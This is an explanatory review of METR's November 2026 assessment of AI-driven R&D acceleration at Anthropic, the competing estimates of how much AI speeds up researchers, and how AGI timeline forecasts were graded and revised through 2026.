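On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic provided free tokens but did not pay METR.

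Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared the speed at which AECI scores rose before and after October 2025:

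| Analysis | Speed after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

In dprkay's reading of METR's graph, scores recently rose about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate would be about 15 points a year, and Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress at that rate in one year.

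The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. According to Brinsa, METR said that most of the alternatives that produced the range of 1.1 to 2.9 fitted the data about equally well. That range is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrower interval.

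METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The first explanation would mean that progress sped up less than the main estimate suggests.

### A jump or a faster trend

A single very good model could produce a similar graph. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, scores would rise sharply in spring 2026 and then go back to improving at their old pace, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep them rising faster.

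Unreleased models helped to separate the two. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support the idea of a single jump, but argues that the newer internal models rule it out. The internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

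dprkay tried a mixture of the two, a jump at Mythos followed by a somewhat steeper trend. It fitted quite well with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos Preview to affect later research gave 1.69. On this view, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. With so few models and such wide margins of error, the public graph cannot exclude this.

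### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

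Some of the interviews show how AI could speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI, and one preferred an explanation that the published version gives only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

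*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had also roughly doubled in speed when the company introduced reasoning models in mid-to-late 2024. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate that year. It sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, which may simply be because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later there.

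This objection is serious because OpenAI's acceleration lasted, even though coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it. A lasting change at Anthropic is therefore not enough to show that AI caused it. METR partly allows for the objection by attributing much of the late-2025 change to other causes. But METR also thinks that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

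Later models will help decide between the explanations. If a new training method caused a one-time change in the rate of progress, scores should keep rising at about the present rate. If AI is the main cause, better models should further speed up the development of the next ones, unless research gets harder quickly enough to cancel the gain.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic could redact any information that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

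Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on what caused the acceleration. METR had good reasons to be careful, and it disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its later access to companies.

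The redactions matter most for predictions about future progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The tests behind AECI also use well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models scored close to full marks on a growing number of them. METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. Models did less well on the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

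### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

It matters whether the speed-up is slightly below or above 2 because Anthropic uses that number as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for meeting the threshold. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

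| Date | Statement by | Speed of Anthropic's progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | "Well short of" a doubling caused by AI |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than 2x |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2x, with more than 2x plausible |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
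| November 2026 | METR | About 2x |

According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

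Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the condition of doubled progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already met it. That is a reasonable reading, but METR's numbers are not enough to confirm it. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, its contribution was slightly less than a doubling. METR also compared recent progress with the average since March 2024 rather than with the fastest earlier period.

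### Why researchers would have to speed up by more than 2x

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, because their work is only one input to better software, which is only one input to better models.

The first step separates software's contribution to progress from training compute's. Suppose each normally contributes half of a year's progress. If total progress doubles while training compute's contribution stays the same, software has to contribute 1.5 years' worth, three times as much as before. If software normally contributes two thirds, its contribution has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

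The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

AI speeds up labour but does not supply more chips. If experiment compute stays on its usual path, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine.

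Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because AI has to help more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each later improvement takes more work, and Anthropic cannot hire people fast enough to make up for this.

Cotra compares a speed-up of 10 to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days while one passes outside. Thinking, reading and meetings would all have to go ten times as fast, as well as programming. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way.

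The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. The next table repeats the two steps for different values, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software normally contributes between half and two thirds of progress. It leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall progress | Part due to AI | Software progress | Researchers' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 1.3x | 1.5x to 1.6x | 2.2x to 2.7x |
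| 1.5x (lower end of METR's interval) | 1.4x | 1.6x to 1.8x | 2.6x to 3.2x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.7x | 2.1x to 2.4x | 4.3x to 6.0x |
| 2.8x (upper end) | 2.4x | 3.2x to 3.9x | 10x to 15x |

Squaring turns a moderate uncertainty about progress into a large uncertainty about the number of people. The result also depends on the assumption of equal importance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested an exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, which would reduce Cotra's range from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4.

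As long as computing power limits research, doubling overall progress requires more than doubling researchers' speed. The figure of 10 has much weaker support, since it rests on a contested measurement, a guess about the cause and a simple formula.

### An estimate from the volume of code

Thomas Kwa of METR approached the same question from the other end, starting with how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Kwa used the eightfold increase of the second quarter and assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. In the simplest model, their total output rises by

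8^0.5 = 2.83

This assumes that AI helped only with code and that each new line is worth as much as an old one. Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace a researcher's other work. Demirer and colleagues had used the same measure for code and review.

| Elasticity | Coding speed needed for 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researchers' speed |
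|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The last column hardly changes. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same amount.

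The value of the new code is a bigger problem. In METR's first trial, developers tended to write more lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Allowing for AI helping less with the most important code lowers that figure further, to between 1.84 and 2.08. Staff also write code for things they would never have bothered to make before, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks, which adds lines but not much research.

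Kwa settled on about 2.5, noting that others at METR disagreed. This is well below Cotra's 4 to 9, but Kwa's estimate covers only coding agents in spring 2026, while Cotra's covers every kind of help from AI in the autumn. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simplest estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Updating the calculation does not resolve the difference, because the result now depends heavily on the assumed elasticity. With the later figure of 45 times as much code, the simplest formula gives 6.7, which is within Cotra's range, but an elasticity of 0.5 gives 3.7 and an elasticity of 2 gives 12. These figures make no allowance for longer or less useful code. Kwa's result was stable across elasticities only because the increase was close to eightfold.

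### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees give some of the highest estimates. In October 2026 they reported a figure of about 12, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her own figure of 10. The reports came from informal polls on the company's Slack, where people voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

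| Estimate | Period | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Before the Mythos announcement in April 2026 | 1.6x, engineering only | An outsider's judgment |
| Anthropic staff | March 2026 | 4x (median) | Survey |
| Kwa | April to June 2026 | About 2.5x | Volume of code |
| Cotra | October 2026 | 4x to 9x, perhaps 10x | METR's estimate of progress |
| Anthropic staff | October 2026 | 12x (average) | Emoji polls |

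*My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6. Staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate of 4 at around the same time. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a speed-up of 4 would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI tools and having technical staff who, without AI, could do four hours of work in every hour without tiring. The post describes this as very unlikely.

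People answering a survey may be thinking only of the speedup on particular tasks. A researcher who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours has done that task 12 times as fast, but may still wait three days for a training run and spend an afternoon deciding what the result means.

METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's first trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge their own speed.

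Given these objections, the 12x figure should not count as confirmation of Cotra's estimate. But the objections don't show that the true gain is small, since the early-2025 trial tested much weaker tools. Under Cotra's assumptions, a real fourfold speed-up in March would have made overall progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling.

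METR still considers surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise very hard to study. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer answer options and frame the questions differently. A randomised trial would be more reliable, but METR had already struggled to find willing developers for its second one.

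## How the forecasts scored and how they changed, December 2025 to November 2026

During 2025, many forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI later, but in early 2026 they began moving them earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks individual forecasters, shows that only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, and that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. By then, people could also check the predictions of early 2025 against results.

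### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means they were moving at the same pace, and 0.5 means half that pace.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and reached $500 billion six months later, in October. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June, after two months. The multiplier is therefore about 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

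Across all the measures, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI systems go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of that year is 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The project then changed the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

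The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging them by category first gave 58–66%, while the plain average of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and averaging by category was meant to keep that subject from dominating the result.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, uplift in AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. The objection still holds for uplift, which matters most to the scenario's plot. The authors explained that they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a level.

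A multiplier below 1 is also roughly what the authors expected, since, according to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The new estimate is not directly comparable with the previous one because it left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the scenario's worst misses. They thought their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, since China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

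### Forecasts of capability

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| AI 2025 survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40% |
| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
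| Cotra, January 2026: 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February |

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, although the benchmark's faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall.

The scenario scored much better on METR's time horizons. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model in which the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the line on a graph that the authors had published by mistake.

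The model's curve gets steeper with time, so the early part is the easiest to match. The curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives METR's May figure for Claude Mythos Preview as 3 hours 6 minutes. If that figure doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December, a tenth of the curve's value.

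Cotra's forecast went out of date fastest. On 14 January 2026, Cotra extended METR's long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case the faster recent growth continued, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was halfway to that median. In March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

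Neither forecast can be scored with confidence, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. In November, The Information reported a time horizon of a working week, which would be at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of 100 hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic, and their error was slight.

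The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. By November 2026, AI had helped settle two of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who expects another two-point gain after that first step will predict 6%, but the same rate of progress leads to 8%, then 16%.

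Todd chose which forecasts to include in this scorecard and graded some of his own. Its results also fit 2026 better than 2025, when the SWE-bench forecasts were too high.

### A forecast that is still open

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, set criteria for checking this prediction. Powerful AI would have to be capable of automating AI research almost completely, as well as most white-collar jobs that can be done remotely and the remote part of most companies' scientific research. The prediction would be wrong if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

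Redwood Research estimated about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, mainly because it would require progress far above the trend. METR's long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both by May, which weakens Redwood's argument.

The post also described what the preceding months would look like if Anthropic was right. Research engineers would be working about five times as fast by September 2026, which is within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 times for Anthropic's researchers in October. Agents would also succeed at most randomly chosen engineering tasks that would take the company's engineers many months. No published measurement shows agents doing that, and the time horizons estimated for real work inside AI companies were far shorter.

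### Forecasts of deployment

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| AI 2025 survey: combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | About twice as much |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
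| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Almost everyone underestimated revenue, though Todd, who predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may be an exception. However, 5.7% of work tasks is still a small share. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The evidence therefore suggests that spending on AI is growing fast while the economy as a whole is changing slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*.

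*AI 2027* also described how people would use agents in 2025. The AI Futures Project judged the scenario correct about personal assistants, which struggled to find users, and fairly accurate about coding and research agents. People did give coding agents more independence, and Claude Code's revenue grew quickly. The agents were perhaps slightly more reliable than the scenario suggested, and few people assigned them work through chat programs such as Slack. These assessments seem fair, although the project was grading its own scenario.

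The scenario was less accurate about the gap between companies. It put its fictional leader, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the real gap between the top American companies is at most two months.

Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong on any ordinary reading. If he meant Anthropic's own code, it came true late. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's contributions in September 2026, 18 months after he made the forecast, which had allowed three to six months. This matches Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months.

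Reaching 90% was also a weaker sign of faster work than it seemed. In late 2025, Redwood Research pointed out that Claude was probably already writing most of Anthropic's committed code, yet staff reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

The anonymous tracker *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts Amodei's forecast as missed, along with Sam Altman's that in 2025 agents might "join the workforce" and materially change the output of companies. Altman's is harder to grade because programmers were delegating whole tasks to agents by the end of that year, but there was little sign that agents had materially changed the output of companies in general.

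### December 2025: a new model and later dates

While grading the old predictions, the AI Futures Project kept revising its forecast date for the Automated Coder milestone. A leading AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to reach than the Superhuman Coder in the original scenario.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
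|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) made the first revision, using a completely rebuilt model. With Lifland's central values, the original model had put the Superhuman Coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031, about five years later.

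| Reason for the delay | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for several inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of these five came from observing slower progress than expected on 80% time horizons. The rest came from reconsidering how to model AI research or what to assume about the future.

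The largest correction was to how the model handled diminishing returns. Under the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, progress would also stay twice as fast, even as the easier ideas ran out. The old model also overestimated how much partly automated research would help, and about half of that error came from the bug that Lifland and Jurkovic reported the same month.

Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, so his view changed less than the model did. The corrections also support titotal's critique from six months earlier.

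Kokotajlo also wrote that he would move his date earlier if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or accelerated, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. The evidence he most wanted was a reliable series of measurements of coding uplift. He worried that by 2027 METR would have given up measuring time horizons because longer tasks cost so much to build. METR reached the limit of its tasks well before then.

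### April 2026: faster growth in time horizons

The April revision was based on the kind of evidence Kokotajlo had named. The AI Futures Project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's revised task set. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years of human work, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered this to one year.

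A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about one hour, and a working year has about 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 1 hour | Doubling time | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.6 | 5.5 months | 69 |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 4 months | 50 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 4 months | 44 |

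The shorter doubling time moves the forecast 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another six. The actual model gives earlier dates because it also allows growth to accelerate.

Part of the faster growth came from METR's new tasks. The revision also reflected how well the new models did and how quickly Claude Code's revenue was rising.

A lower requirement is easier to defend if long projects are collections of shorter ones. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but that any project lasting years has to be divided into parts. An agent that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might then contribute to projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need to understand the whole might itself take two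 months.

### August 2026: extending coding uplift

By August the forecasters wanted an alternative to time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland and colleagues therefore turned to coding uplift at AI companies.

Their simplest version of the model needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, because an uplift of 1x means no help at all. The time required is:

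months = doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

With these numbers, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

| Months after August 2026 | Gain | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2x |
| 5 | 2 | 3x |
| 10 | 4 | 5x |
| 15 | 8 | 9x |
| 20 | 16 | 17x |
| 21 | 19 | 20x |

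The answer depends on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. METR measured an uplift of 1.04x among the new recruits in its second trial, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff had reported about 4x.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4x | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | May 2029 |
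| Current uplift of 1.04x | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32x | September 2028 |

The evidence for the growth rate was also weak. According to Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model, lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for other researchers' judgment.

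Lifland and colleagues correctly argue that if people always exaggerate the gain to the same degree, their answers will still give the right growth rate. But the degree of exaggeration may have differed between surveys, because the first figure came from a group chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, who may not be comparable with the later respondents.

The full model combined three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo thought this was some reason for more confidence. But the same forecasters had chosen the inputs for each method, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured inputs that gave the answers they expected.

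The August dates were only slightly earlier than April's and still very uncertain. Lifland gave an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. He set his median later than the model's to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, chose January 2029.

From August, the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company slowing it down. The earlier work was ambiguous about this.

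### November 2026: a much earlier date for automated research

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

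This milestone comes after the Automated Coder because it also requires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Reaching it in 2027 would mean that coding had also been automated by then.

By METR's figures, the pace had doubled, and AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The 1.7x estimate put reality about five months ahead of *AI 2027* on uplift, the measure on which the scenario had scored worst in the spring.

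They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed-up each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
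| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

In the last method, the forecasters ran their August model many times with different assumptions and discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November did not match 1.7x. In the remaining runs, automation was already advancing very quickly, so the next milestone also comes very soon.

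This procedure assumes that the model was sound and that events followed one of its less likely paths. If the model was wrong, the surviving runs are also unreliable. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had failed to predict METR's result, but reached no strong conclusions.

The answer also depends on how quickly AI's contribution has grown. The predicted dates moved later when the runs also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May. These runs involve slower growth than most of those selected by the November figure alone. The 1.2x figure fits Todd's spring estimate, in which he accepted that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive and calculated that this would speed up overall progress about 1.2 times.

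### How much rests on one redacted report

Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their biggest source of evidence. METR warned that much of the material Anthropic had redacted was ambiguous, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be about 1.24x, roughly the forecasters' estimate for May.

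Two of the six methods do not use METR's estimate. They extrapolate from the speed-ups that staff report and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. They give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028, later than most of the other results but earlier than the forecasters had expected in August. Both methods use Anthropic's figures, so neither is an independent check from another company. In October, Google DeepMind, the only competitor to publish a comparable judgment, had reported no significant acceleration.

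METR's measurement of Mythos Preview in May is also evidence for caution. Todd had calculated from Anthropic's capability index that the model should have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would have been six months of progress in two months. He called this a key result to watch. The measured horizon was about half as long. With a doubling time of four months, that means about four months less progress than he had calculated, which puts the model roughly on the existing trend.

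The November forecast may still be right. The authors published it quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they said the modelling might contain errors. The evidence seems to justify a much higher probability for 2027 than they gave in August, but putting it above 50% means relying heavily on one estimate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, comes to a similar view. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. One answer is that the companies have reasons to exaggerate, and METR was the first outside group to examine Anthropic's evidence in such detail.

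### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of April and May 2026 produced much later dates. It asked about a commercially available AI that meets two conditions:

- **Ability:** it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
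- **Cost:** running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster chose 2047.

| | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 |
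|---|---|---|
| Work the AI must do | AI research | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Availability | One company can use it internally | On sale |
| Test | Its abilities | Agreement by more than half of the panel |
| Assumption | No deliberate slowdown | It happens before 2100 |
| Date | Likely in 2027 | Median expert 2050 |

Much of the gap comes from these differences. An AI could replace researchers at Anthropic and still fail the panel's test because it did legal work poorly, cost too much or was not on sale. A government could also delay the AI's release for years without making the November forecast wrong. The panel answered before METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical results, and it had already come to see AI as likely to be more important. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the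 century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The panel's median is more than 20 years later, even though its definition requires no more ability, so the two groups disagree about how soon AI will be able to do most intellectual work, and different wording cannot explain the gap.

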